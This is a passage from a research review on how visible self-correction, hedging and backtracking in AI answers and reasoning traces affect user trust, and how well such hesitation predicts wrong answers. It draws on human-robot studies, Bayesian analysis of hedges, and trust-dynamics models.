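| Bluvstein and colleagues: humanness (1 to 7) | 3.45 | 3.50 | 4.07 | Not tested |
| Hamacher and colleagues: trust (1 to 5) | 2.57 | Not tested | 2.00 in silence, 2.66 with speech and an apology | Not tested |

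None of these studies compares how corrected and uncorrected errors affect trust. The closest evidence is from the research on typing errors, where correcting an error rather than leaving it improved only how human the agent seemed.

### The pratfall effect

Both Bluvstein et al. and Sen and Lee relate their results to the pratfall effect, an older finding about people. In *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness*, Aronson, Willerman and Floyd (1966) had students listen to a recording of someone supposedly trying out for a quiz team. The candidate answered hard questions either very well or only moderately well, and in some recordings he then spilled coffee on himself. The spill made the excellent candidate more likeable and the mediocre one less so. The usual explanation is that a small mishap makes a very capable person seem more approachable.

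The effect occurs only if the person has already shown they are good at something. This suggests that a slip might raise users' opinion of an AI system they already think highly of and lower their opinion of one they doubt.

That condition may not be reliable, though. In *Competence and transcendence in interpersonal attraction*, Jones (1987) tested the idea again with a mishap involving a computer and candidates at three levels of ability. People preferred those who had blundered among the incompetent and merely competent candidates, but not among the superior ones. This is close to the opposite of the original pattern.

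Jones also distinguished blunders that are peripheral to the skill being demonstrated from those that are central to it, and proposed that peripheral blunders are more likely to make someone attractive. Spilling coffee isn't evidence of how well a candidate answers quiz questions. A typing error is similarly peripheral for an agent that gives information, whereas dropping an egg is central for a robot whose job is to hand over eggs. The results for both machines fit this distinction, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm it. Most errors in a reasoning trace, such as a wrong sum or a misread condition, would be central.

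The effect also concerns liking, and people can like someone without believing them. Users in every group liked Drew about equally but disagreed about whether to trust it. A spilled coffee is also a mishap rather than a correction. Bluvstein and colleagues observe that in studies where errors made someone more appealing, the person almost always fixed or at least acknowledged the error. If so, part of the apparent benefit of making mistakes may come from how people recover from them.

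### Revision at the user's request

The systems described so far appeared to notice their own errors, but users can also ask a language model to try again. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. One planner was a conventional search program whose plans were always right. The others used a language model, and half of their plans were wrong.

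In one version of the language model planner, participants chose one of two lines in the plan, and the model rewrote the plan from that line on. Trust after the revision averaged 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the same planner without revision. The difference was not statistically significant. It was also small compared with the effect of producing correct plans, since trust in the conventional planner reached 6.27.

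The comparison isn't fair either. Before the second rating, only the people who used the planner without revision were told whether its plan had been correct, and half the time it was wrong. Ratings were also already 0.15 points higher for the planner with revision before people saw a revision or received this feedback. The remaining 0.45 points could come from seeing the revision or just from not being told that the plan was wrong.

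Participants also judged the plans slightly less accurately when they could revise them, averaging 1.38 correct decisions out of 2, compared with 1.52. This difference could also be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have examined the revised plan less critically because they assumed the planner would correct itself. But the same model produced both plans, and the new one was not guaranteed to be better. If both differences are real, seeing a revision made people trust the planner more and made them worse at spotting its errors.

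This is the only experiment of the four to record whether people accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. The other three asked for ratings, and when the system corrected itself, it fixed the error that people were judging. None of those three tested what happens when a system fixes one mistake but leaves another, like the assistant that corrects £520 to £540 and still arrives at £513.

### Before and after the answer

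In all of these experiments, the correction came after the system had acted or given its output. Drew had made its claim, the agent had sent its message, the egg had fallen and the planner had presented its plan. Backtracking in a reasoning trace usually comes earlier, before the model has given an answer.

A customer who reads "£520. Wait, that should be £540" sees the correction before acting on the wrong figure. If the assistant instead quotes £513 and corrects it to £516 ten minutes later, the customer may already have passed the lower figure to a colleague or agreed a budget. The correction still limits the harm, but the customer has to go back to the colleague or revise the budget.

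The timing of a correction also affects what users can infer from a mistake. If the system corrects itself after giving an answer, the mistake got past any checks it had made. If it abandons a wrong step in its trace, the mistake did not reach the answer, so it is weaker evidence that the system's final answers are often wrong. Even so, someone who opens the trace after reading a tidy answer may be surprised by how many attempts it took, or alarmed to see a draft if they expected a finished calculation.

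The boundary between the two isn't always clear. If a chatbot's answer opens with £513 and ends with "actually, it is £516", the correction is part of the answer, but anyone who stops reading after the first line will miss it. Some designers have also made chatbots correct themselves before sending a message. *Beyond Words* (2025) describes a chatbot that edits its text as it types, imitating a person who has second thoughts before pressing "send".

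Models can backtrack without correcting themselves. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 84–89% of traces proposed only one distinct answer, so most backtracking did not change the answer. A reader of such a trace sees repeated doubt about a single answer, which is closer to repeated hedging than to correcting an error.

### Experiments on backtracking in a trace

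No published experiment appears to vary backtracking in a reasoning trace while keeping the answer the same. This comparison is needed to tell whether the hesitation itself affects trust, because models may backtrack more on questions they are likely to get wrong.

Lim and colleagues came close to testing visible self-correction when they compared six reasoning formats. Their survey of reasoning methods includes a category for iterative self-correction, but none of the six formats belongs to it. They started with 140 problems and kept the 27 for which all six formats led to the correct answer, so that differences in people's judgements could not come from differences in the answers.

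In *Think²* (2026), people compared pairs of reasoning traces without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. They recorded whether each trace acknowledged uncertainty, whether it attempted a revision and whether the revision improved the final answer. They then judged which trace was more trustworthy. Since a revision could improve the answer, people who preferred a trace with revisions might only have preferred its better answer.

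The most direct observations come from *ReTrace* (2025), which tested two ways of turning long reasoning traces into interactive diagrams. Some participants said they became more doubtful after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitations. Most of the others said the opposite and linked their trust to understanding how the model had reached its result. People who read the same kind of trace thus seem to reach opposite conclusions about self-correction. In Sun and colleagues' study of flawed rationales, some participants also said they liked to see an AI system correct itself.

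These remarks are not measured effects, and every display in the study came from a trace that included the hesitations. The questions were also easy. Participants judged correctness accurately in 17 of 18 cases with the raw trace, and in 16 and 17 of 18 with the diagrams, so any extra doubt was unlikely to help or harm their decisions.

The content of a reasoning trace can affect how people see a chatbot. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that displayed no thinking, emotionally supportive thinking, or thinking that stressed expertise. Their ratings of trust and empathy differed between versions. But all the displayed thoughts were composed and purposeful, and the versions did not differ in how often the chatbot changed its mind.

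An experiment on backtracking could show right and wrong answers, each with two versions of the reasoning trace that are identical except that one includes a mistake and its correction. If researchers added these corrected mistakes equally often to right and wrong answers, like the randomly placed hedges in the medical experiment, any improvement in people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones would have to come from reading the other steps more carefully. Any decline would have to come from taking the correction as proof that the other steps were sound.

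Until someone runs that experiment, the others are a limited guide. Sen and Lee's main comparison doesn't apply to a trace, because the model is normally the only one making corrections. For traces, the useful comparison is between a corrected mistake and no mistake, and the experiments with machines gave conflicting results on this. People trusted the silent robot less after it dropped an egg and tried again, but thought better of the agent that fixed its typing. A wrong sum that a model corrects in its trace is a failure at the task, like the dropped egg, but does no harm, like the typing error. A trace may also contain many such mistakes, whereas none of the systems in these experiments made more than two.

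## What hesitation and backtracking say about correctness

A customer who reads "Wait, that should be £540" and trusts the total less may be making a sensible inference or a mistake, depending on the model. Researchers can study this without users by collecting thousands of answers or traces, marking each as right or wrong, and checking whether hesitation is more common in the wrong ones.

Hesitation might predict errors without correcting them. Backtracking might also correct errors, in which case a model could hesitate often and still be right. Hesitant wording such as "wait" may or may not accompany a change in the answer the model would give at that moment, so a trace could be full of it while the answer stayed the same. For someone deciding whether to accept an answer, only how well hesitation predicts errors matters directly. Whether the model corrects errors or changes its answer helps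 explain why that prediction is good or poor.

### What a hedge predicts

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, counted hedges in short factual answers from five open-weight models. They asked 142 questions in two versions, one complete and one with the key reference missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. About 44% of the 1,169 answers they gave across both versions were wrong.

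Wording such as "I think" or "might" appeared in 24.7% of the wrong answers and 11.1% of the right ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, which measures how strongly a hedge points to an error. Bayes' rule combines it with how often the model is wrong in general:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{hedge})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{hedge})}=\frac{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}$$

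With 44% of answers wrong, the odds of error are 44 to 56, or 0.79. A hedge multiplies these odds by 2.2, to about 1.75, which raises the chance of error to 64%. The absence of a hedge lowers the chance only to 40%, because 75.3% of wrong answers and 88.9% of correct ones have no hedge, a likelihood ratio of 0.85.

The next table applies the same two ratios to hypothetical models that make fewer mistakes:

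| Share of all answers that are wrong | Chance of error with a hedge | Chance of error without a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (the models tested) | 64% | 40% |
| 20% | 36% | 17% |
| 5% | 10% | 4% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.8% |

The hedge is equally informative in every row, but a more accurate model gives many more right answers, some of which are also hedged. If a model gets 50 answers in 1,000 wrong, it hedges about 12 of those 50 and about 105 of the 950 right ones, so nearly nine out of ten hedged answers are correct. A user who rejects every hedged answer makes far more mistakes than one who ignores the hedges.

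In the earlier analysis of stated uncertainty, hedges increased the number of correct decisions only if more than half of the hedged answers were wrong. With a likelihood ratio of 2.2, this happens only if the model is wrong at least 31% of the time overall. Few people would keep using such a model for factual questions, though some questions are hard enough that even a good model would be wrong that often. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the minimum error rate falls to about 13%.

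Even when a hedge is a poor reason to reject an answer, it can be a good reason to check it. Someone who checked only the hedged answers of the model with a 5% error rate would check about 12% of its answers and catch about 25% of its errors. That is about twice as many errors as they would catch by checking the same number of answers at random, but they would still miss most of them.

The likelihood ratio may be different for a better model. Among the five models, Google's Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super hedged 17.5%. As models improve, they may stop making the errors they used to hedge but still make the ones they state confidently, which would make hedges less informative. But training could also make hedging more selective. The table shows what happens when only the error rate changes.

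### Guesses without hedges

A careful speaker would hedge when a question is missing a reference. For example, a model that names a tribe without knowing which chief the question means is guessing. Answers to these incomplete questions were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for complete questions, but the models stated an assumption or noted the missing context in only 27 of 471 such answers.

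The published rates allow a comparison of hedges in the two versions:

| | Hedged, of wrong answers | Hedged, of right answers | Likelihood ratio | Error rate with a hedge | Error rate without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete question | 22.3% | 8.2% | 2.7 | 64% | 35% |
| Reference missing | 27.3% | 16.4% | 1.7 | 64% | 49% |

Unhedged answers were much more likely to be wrong when the question was incomplete, and their wording gave no sign of this. Hedged answers were equally likely to be wrong whether the question was complete or incomplete.

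Sadi and colleagues summarise the signal with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more doubt than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. The hedges gave 0.56, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

Some features of the study limit how widely its numbers apply. Many of the questions came from a collection designed to make models fail, and 14 of the 142 referred to answer options that the models never saw, so the 44% error rate is not typical. The raters did not count "likely" or "generally" as hedges. The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or set it to the lowest level, so the results describe hedges in final answers. Hesitation is much more common in long reasoning traces and may mean something different there.

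### Long traces and wrong traces

*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that explicit changes of approach are 4.1 to 4.3 times more common in wrong traces than in right ones. According to an appendix, the figure is for a single word, "alternatively", in traces from Nvidia's Nemotron models. It compares how many times the word occurs per trace, and wrong traces tend to be much longer, so it isn't a likelihood ratio and can't be compared directly with the one for hedges in answers, which is about half as large.

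Correct and incorrect reasoning traces can differ greatly in length. On hard problems, the small Nemotron model that Lee and colleagues studied most closely was right 88% of the time when it finished within 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but 0.6% of the time when it used between 10,000 and 25,000. A trace ten times as long will contain about ten times as many uses of almost any common word, including words unrelated to doubt.

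Lee and colleagues separated the markers from length by sorting 960 traces into five groups by length and counting each behaviour per 100 words. The traces covered the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with 32 traces for each problem. The researchers' list of hedges included "wait", "hmm", "actually" and "not sure", so it covers much of what a reader would see as backtracking. These words occurred about 0.5 times per 100 words whether the final answer was right or wrong. Changes of approach stayed below 0.08 per 100 words.

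The clearest sign of an error was recomputation, defined as deriving the same number at least three times. Among the shortest traces, the wrong ones contained 14.6 such events per 100 words and the right ones 4.9. In the next-shortest group, the figures were 9.9 and 5.2. In every group except the longest, wrong traces recomputed numbers at 1.5 to 3 times the rate of right ones. Phrases such as "which is impossible" were also somewhat more frequent, relative to length, in wrong traces. The paper's abstract lists hedging among the behaviours that length does not explain, but the paper's measurements support this only for some of the other behaviours, not for hedging.

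A user can benefit from a marker that predicts errors without knowing why it does. If "wait" is common in wrong traces only because those traces are long, a reader who grows suspicious after the twentieth "wait" will often be right. But the reader can already see that the trace is long. In these traces, repetition of the same number helped predict errors even once length was known, but "wait" did not.

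In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found instead that correct responses had a lower density of hedges. Correct responses were also shorter and had a lower density of "thinking" markers. They tested reasoning models on mathematics, science and programming problems, mostly using models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, along with an early version of Alibaba's QwQ. They also cite earlier work by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues in which hedges were a better sign of correctness than length.

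Counting markers relative to length should correct for longer traces simply containing more of them, so the two results do conflict. The papers used different models, tasks and word lists, any of which could explain the conflict. A reader can't safely assume that a rule such as "many hedges mean a wrong answer" holds for one model because it holds for another.

The papers agree that reasoning models' correct responses tend to be shorter than their wrong ones. Wang and colleagues generated 100 responses to each question and compared right and wrong responses to the same question, which removes the effect of question difficulty. Reasoning models' correct responses were still shorter, especially on the hardest problems. For most of the general-purpose models, length had little relation to correctness.

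### Explanations written after the answer

Hedges also predicted errors in much shorter texts. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet label what teachers said in mathematics lessons, for example as restating a pupil's idea or pressing for a reason. The models justified each label in a sentence or so, and the researchers compared 30,300 labels with those of trained educators.

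Justifications of wrong labels used more words such as "might" and "could" per 100 words. The paper's abstract describes faulty reasoning as five times more likely to rely on these words, and twice as likely to use words such as "think" and "realize". For most types of label, the justifications of wrong labels were also longer. Words such as "because" were more common in justifications of correct labels, but they were too rare to help a reader much, at 0.18 per 100 words for correct labels and 0.12 for wrong ones. At those rates, such a word would appear in about one in 28 justifications of 20 words when the label was correct, and one in 42 when it was wrong.

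Counting hedging words doesn't show whose doubt they express. Ahtisham and colleagues give an example of uncertainty leaking into a faulty justification, in which Gemini describes a teacher who clarified the idea that "the measurement might not be the whole volume". The "might" is part of the idea being discussed in the classroom, and the justification expresses no doubt about Gemini's label. Lessons in which people are unsure may be harder to label, which would link hedges with errors even if the models never expressed uncertainty of their own.

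The same paper shows that words other than hedges also help predict whether a label is right. A program trained on all the words in the justifications correctly predicted whether the label was right in 81% of held-out test cases. For instance, it learned that "verbatim" was a good sign when the label was "restating". It erred most often on Claude's justifications and least often on those of GPT-5 and o3. Few users will learn cues this specific, but a developer could build them into a warning.

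### How often backtracking repairs an error

If backtracking usually corrected wrong answers, a hesitant trace could be a good sign even if hesitation occurred mainly on hard problems. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether backtracking has this effect in eight reasoning models, from small ones to a full-sized version of DeepSeek-R1. They collected 3,427 traces from each model on five sets of mathematics problems.

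Kang and colleagues used another language model to find every place in a trace where the original model reached a possible final answer. People checked 426 of these and judged 94% to be correctly identified. The researchers call the text between one such answer and the next a reflection. A reflection confirms the earlier answer if the two are the same, and corrects it if the earlier answer was wrong and the next is right.

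Over 90% of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models and datasets less than 2% corrected it. The final answer was right only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more often than the first one, although the text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens.

The gain in accuracy is a better guide than the 2% figure to how many of their errors models repair. Most reflections follow an answer that is already right and so have nothing to correct, and even a trace with one correction may contain half a dozen confirmations. If a model's first answers are wrong 20% of the time, a gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points would mean that it repaired 7% to 17.5% of its errors, after subtracting any right answers that it spoiled. A customer who assumed, as in the earlier example, that an assistant fixes 60% of its mistakes would greatly overestimate how many this model fixes.

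The count also leaves out everything before the first possible answer. If the assistant writes "£520. Wait, that should be £540" while working towards a total, Kang and colleagues would not count the correction as a reflection. Such corrections may be more useful than later ones. In Du and colleagues' geometry problem, the useful check was of this kind, and it found a sign error. So the evidence against reflection applies mainly to the checking a model does after it has reached an answer.

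Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, looked more closely at those endings. They divided traces into steps and sorted 277,534 steps into 17 categories, 9,841 by hand and the rest with a language model. Four categories are kinds of reflection: checking the work so far, asking what would have happened under other conditions, looking for the cause of a mistake, and changing strategy. Most reflection after an answer was of the first kind and rarely led to a substantial revision.

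When the researchers prompted models to reflect more fully, the models fixed 43 of 62 cases in which self-correction had previously failed. This suggests that the models could have found many of the errors but usually double-checked in the wrong place. Because all 62 cases were failures, the result doesn't show how often the same prompt would lead a model to abandon a right answer. The automatic sorting was also less reliable for some of the rarer kinds of reflection, including the search for a cause, and these kinds distinguish a deep check from a shallow one.

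Continued checking can also do harm. Lee and colleagues describe a competition problem in which the model reached the correct answer, 279, and then expressed doubt about it. It tried another approach, got 279 again, and continued until it reached its length limit without giving a final answer. A reader who took the hesitation as a reason to doubt 279 would have been wrong.

Lee and colleagues propose training models out of this habit by rewarding the stretches of a trace that lead to a right answer and penalising those that lead away from one. In the best-performing version, hedges became 14% less dense than in a model with otherwise similar training, and changes of approach fell by 41%. Phrases that flag a contradiction became 13% more common, and average accuracy rose from 58.1% to 59.5%. Lee and colleagues take the extra contradiction phrases as a sign of useful self-checking. That interpretation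 fits the results on three of the four problem sets only loosely, and on the fourth, AIME 2025, these phrases became a third more common while accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. Training can evidently change how much a model hesitates without changing its accuracy very much, so hesitation that users have learned to interpret in one model may mean something else in its successor.

Kang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why models check their answers so much when checking changes so little. They trained two small models on traces that stopped at the first candidate answer or continued to as late as the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on the longest traces improved accuracy by about four points over the shortest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Models may therefore learn to check repeatedly from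 traces that help mainly by improving their first answers.

### When the answer is already settled

A trace can contain hesitation long after the answer has stopped changing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, investigated when this happens by cutting traces off after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. They tested three open-weight models on problems in mathematics, logic and science, and recorded each answer and the probability the model assigned to it.

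Confidence in the final answer usually jumped in a single sentence. In the traces of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The researchers call the sentence with the largest jump the commitment boundary. After it, confidence stayed high, but hedging and re-checking remained frequent.

Where the boundary fell depended mainly on the model. Google's Gemma often settled on an answer after only 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Most of the hesitation a user reads in a Gemma trace may therefore come too late to affect the answer. The published averages may understate how early models settle, because the researchers left out traces where the model could answer correctly without reasoning.

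Before the boundary, some of the hesitation accompanied real changes of answer. In many traces, the model would have given at least one other answer with considerable confidence before it reached its final one. These traces were about 690 tokens long, compared with 306 for the rest. So hesitant wording can accompany a change of answer at one point in a trace but not at another, and nothing marks the boundary for the reader.

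The researchers also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces and checked whether the final answer stayed the same. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, it did in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%. Heavy changes to the text after the boundary therefore altered more than a quarter of the answers, so that text can't have quite as little effect as the paper suggests. The comparison also makes changes to the later text look less damaging, because the model could still rely on the intact earlier part, whereas it had nothing else to rely on when the earlier part was damaged.

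### Internal confidence and the decision to stop

A model might re-check a settled answer because its internal state still reflects uncertainty. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* examined this in three models of 32 billion parameters each. In most traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average, depending on the model. At least half of the proposals before the last one were immediately followed by a word such as "wait" or "but", compared with about 2% or less of the final ones.

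The researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 at each proposal. The ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether it then stopped. They then compared the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text, when it gave high and low ratings. The average difference was a pattern they could add to that activity or subtract from it.

Adding the pattern made a backtracking word less likely to follow, and subtracting it made one more likely. When the researchers kept adding it after a proposal in the middle of a trace, the model went on to make about four fewer proposals and write about 1,300 fewer tokens. When they subtracted it, the model made nearly five more proposals and wrote about 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy hardly changed in either case, so a trace that would look decisive to a user was about as likely to end in a correct answer as one full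 of second thoughts.

This is evidence that backtracking is connected with something like confidence, but it doesn't establish that confidence normally controls backtracking. The researchers point out that a model may use this pattern less in ordinary operation than the intervention does. In one of the three models, the pattern's natural strength did not correlate with whether the model stopped. Models also sometimes end a trace without sounding confident, with a remark that they have spent long enough on the problem and will go with the answer they have.

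Expressions of doubt also affect what a model writes next. When the researchers replaced a model's final proposal with a more doubtful sentence containing the same answer, the model became more likely to backtrack and less likely to finish soon. So even if such words only add to the text, as Kambhampati and colleagues argue, a hedge can lead to more hesitation, whatever caused the model to write it.

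Early doubts may improve a model's answers more than late ones. When the researchers boosted confidence from the first word, average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the model. When they waited until the model had written 5,000 tokens, the change ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.4. The differences are small, and the pattern did not hold for every model on every set of problems.

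### Reading the answers between the doubts

Kang and colleagues found that models reflected more after their first answer on easy problems than on hard ones. On hard problems, more of the trace went into reaching that first answer. A user who trusts a model less because it keeps checking a finished answer may therefore be reacting to a sign that the problem was easy. Long reasoning before the first answer is a better reason for caution than repeated checking afterwards, although both contain the same "wait" and "let me check".

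The answers a model proposes between its doubts are more informative than how often it expresses doubt. If a trace contains two different totals for the chairs, at least one must be wrong, so the reader knows the model has made a mistake on this question. A trace that repeats the same total six times shows no such mistake. In the three 32-billion-parameter models, traces with two distinct answers contained around twice as many proposals as traces with one, so many re-checks can be a sign that the model changed its answer. But when the trace shows the totals, the reader can compare them directly instead of relying on the number of checks.

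Reaching the same answer repeatedly is not strong evidence that it is right, either. Kang and colleagues' confirmations include cases where the model repeated a wrong answer. An assistant that has misread the discount can recalculate the order three times and get £513 each time if it doesn't recheck how it read the discount.

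## Trust after an error, over repeated use

A customer who orders furniture every week sees many totals from the assistant, most of them right. When an invoice shows that one total was wrong, the customer's trust falls, and later correct totals may restore it. An explanation of the error could make the fall smaller, speed up the recovery or change the level at which trust settles. An experiment that has users rate their trust only once, at the end, can't separate these effects.

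### Why one failure outweighs one success

An error affects trust more than a success partly because it is further from what a user who trusts the assistant expects. Suppose someone expects an assistant to be right 90% of the time and moves that expectation a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. A success moves it towards 100%, which is 10 points away, and a failure moves it towards zero, which is 90 points away. The failure therefore changes their trust nine times as much, even though they give both results the same weight.

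People also seem to give failures more weight than successes. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) takes this finding from earlier research on automation, along with two others. A person's trust depends heavily on what it was a moment before, and it stabilizes as they gain experience with the same machine. Giving failures more weight may be sensible, since a wrong total loses the customer money or leads to an awkward phone call, while a right one just lets the order go through.

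### A model of trust over time

Guo and Yang built these regularities into a model in which trust is a number between 0 and 1. The model represents trust by a Beta distribution, a probability curve over that range whose shape depends on two numbers. One of them, α, grows with good experiences, and the other, β, grows with bad ones. Predicted trust after task *i* is the average of the distribution:

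$$\hat{t}_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \beta_i}$$

Each success adds a fixed amount *w*<sup>s</sup> to α, and each failure adds *w*<sup>f</sup> to β. Each person has four parameters, the weights *w*<sup>s</sup> and *w*<sup>f</sup> and the starting values α<sub>0</sub> and β<sub>0</sub>. The larger the starting values, the more slowly new experiences change the person's trust.

The next table is for a hypothetical customer with starting values of 70 and 30. It uses weights from an illustration by Guo and Yang, 20 for a success and 50 for a failure.

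| Event | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
| Right total | 90 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Right total | 110 | 30 | 0.79 |
| Right total | 130 | 30 | 0.81 |
| Right total | 150 | 30 | 0.83 |
| Right total | 170 | 30 | 0.85 |
| Wrong total | 170 | 80 | 0.68 |
| Right total | 190 | 80 | 0.70 |
| Right total | 210 | 80 | 0.72 |

The wrong total lowers the customer's trust by slightly more than the five correct totals had raised it, and it takes 15 correct totals in a row to bring trust back to 0.85. If a failure counted only as much as a success, trust would fall to 0.77 and return to 0.85 after six correct totals.

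If an explanation halved the weight of this failure, to 25, trust would fall only to 0.76 and would recover after eight correct totals. An explanation could also speed up the recovery without reducing the fall, by making each later success count for more. This might happen if the customer could see that the steps behind each new total were sound.

The level that trust eventually reaches is a separate matter. If the system is right with probability *r*, predicted trust approaches

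$$\frac{r\,w^s}{r\,w^s + (1-r)\,w^f}$$

The starting values have dropped out, and so has any single event, so excusing one error has no lasting effect. An explanation can change the final level only if it changes how much failures or successes weigh in general:

| System's accuracy | Final trust if each failure weighs 50 | Final trust if each failure weighs 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.88 |
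| 60% | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Explanations that excuse every failure raise trust in both systems, but more in the worse one. The gap in trust between them shrinks from 41 points to 33, so the customer is less able to tell a good system from a poor one.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones while doing another task. The drones' alerts about possible threats were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Given each person's first ten ratings and one in ten of the rest, the model predicted the remaining ratings with a typical error of 0.07, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two earlier models. For most participants, a failure affected trust more than a success did. The model fit poorly for some participants whose trust swung up and down throughout, and for four who reported almost no trust whatever the drones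 did.

The drones displayed alerts without reasons. The model treats every result as either a success or a failure that the user learns about immediately, so it would count a total of £513 as a success until the invoice arrived. It also cannot record a correct total with a wrong step in the working, which a user might consider a partial failure.

### An explanation that worked later

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, measured the fall and the recovery of trust separately. They had 38 people play a firefighting game with a simulated robot teammate and rate their trust in it from 1 to 10 at intervals. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire. It told half of the players only that it was busy, and told the other half that it first had to help someone leave the building. In both versions it came back after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was identical.

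| | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups. By the end, players who had read why the robot left had regained almost all the trust they had lost, while the others had regained about half. The difference in final ratings was statistically significant. In Guo and Yang's model, the explanation seems to have given later successes more weight. Players who knew why the robot had left may have seen its return as proof that it was still on their side.

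Results from a longer trust questionnaire give less support for the explanation. Scores fell from 70.6 to 64.2 without the explanation and from 72.2 to 66.4 with it. Webb and colleagues count this as evidence for the explanation because only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are nearly the same size.

The robot had also done nothing wrong, so players who forgave it were right to, but a customer may not be right to forgive a wrong total.

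### Recovery after a language model's error

Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, tracked users' trust after a wrong answer. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, they showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer contained an error. Each person saw one of three strategies for limiting the loss of trust: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control. After every question, participants rated how much they trusted the model and how reliable that answer was.

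Trust dropped immediately after the error and then recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings did. Some participants expressed lasting distrust even though the later answers were accurate. Trust recovery did not differ among the three strategies.

The slow recovery may be more reasonable than it sounds. A reliability rating concerns one answer, so a participant who thinks the fourth answer is right can rate it highly straight away. Trust in the model has to take account of all its answers so far. The model had been right 67% of the time after the error (two answers out of three), 75% after the fourth question, 90% after the tenth and 95% after the twentieth. If a participant's trust simply followed that percentage, it would also fall sharply and then recover more and more slowly.

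Martell and colleagues describe the recovery as logarithmic, meaning that trust rises by about the same amount each time the number of answers since the error doubles. Trust therefore recovers about as much between the eighth and sixteenth answers after the error as between the first and second. But a logarithmic curve has no ceiling, so it does not imply that the loss is permanent. A session of 20 questions cannot support the suggestion that early errors "may irrevocably damage" trust calibration.

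The experiment also had no comparison group without a strategy, so the three strategies may have helped equally or not at all. With about 23 people per strategy, the experiment was likely to detect only large differences between them.

*Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026) included a group without any trust repair. Participants built LEGO cars with instructions from an assistant based on a language model. They trusted the assistant significantly more when it acknowledged its mistakes than when it did not, and early acknowledgement tended to work better. Klein and colleagues conclude that such messages matter for calibrating trust appropriately. Higher trust alone can't establish that, but someone partway through building a car clearly benefits from hearing which step was wrong.

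### When people can stop using the system

In most of these experiments, participants kept seeing the system's work after it failed, which gave their trust a chance to recover. Outside an experiment, a customer annoyed by a wrong invoice can go back to a calculator. They would then see no more correct totals from the system, and in Guo and Yang's model their trust would stay at 0.68 indefinitely. Experiments that keep showing participants the system's work may therefore make recovery look more likely than it is.

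In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied whether people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In five studies, participants saw forecasts by a statistical algorithm, by a person, by both or by neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

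The students who worked with the camouflage aid also came to distrust reliable aids. Such distrust can lead people to choose a less accurate alternative. For example, if an AI assistant gets 5% of invoice totals wrong and a colleague gets 10% wrong, a customer who switches to the colleague after one bad invoice will have twice as many bad invoices. Switching would be a good decision if the colleague were more accurate.

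*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Displayed reasoning might have a similar effect, because a customer who can see that the discount was wrongly taken off the delivery charge can correct the total instead of discarding it. The feedback and control that Martell and colleagues offered did no better than their other strategies, but they asked about trust, not whether people would keep using the model.

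### Early and late mistakes

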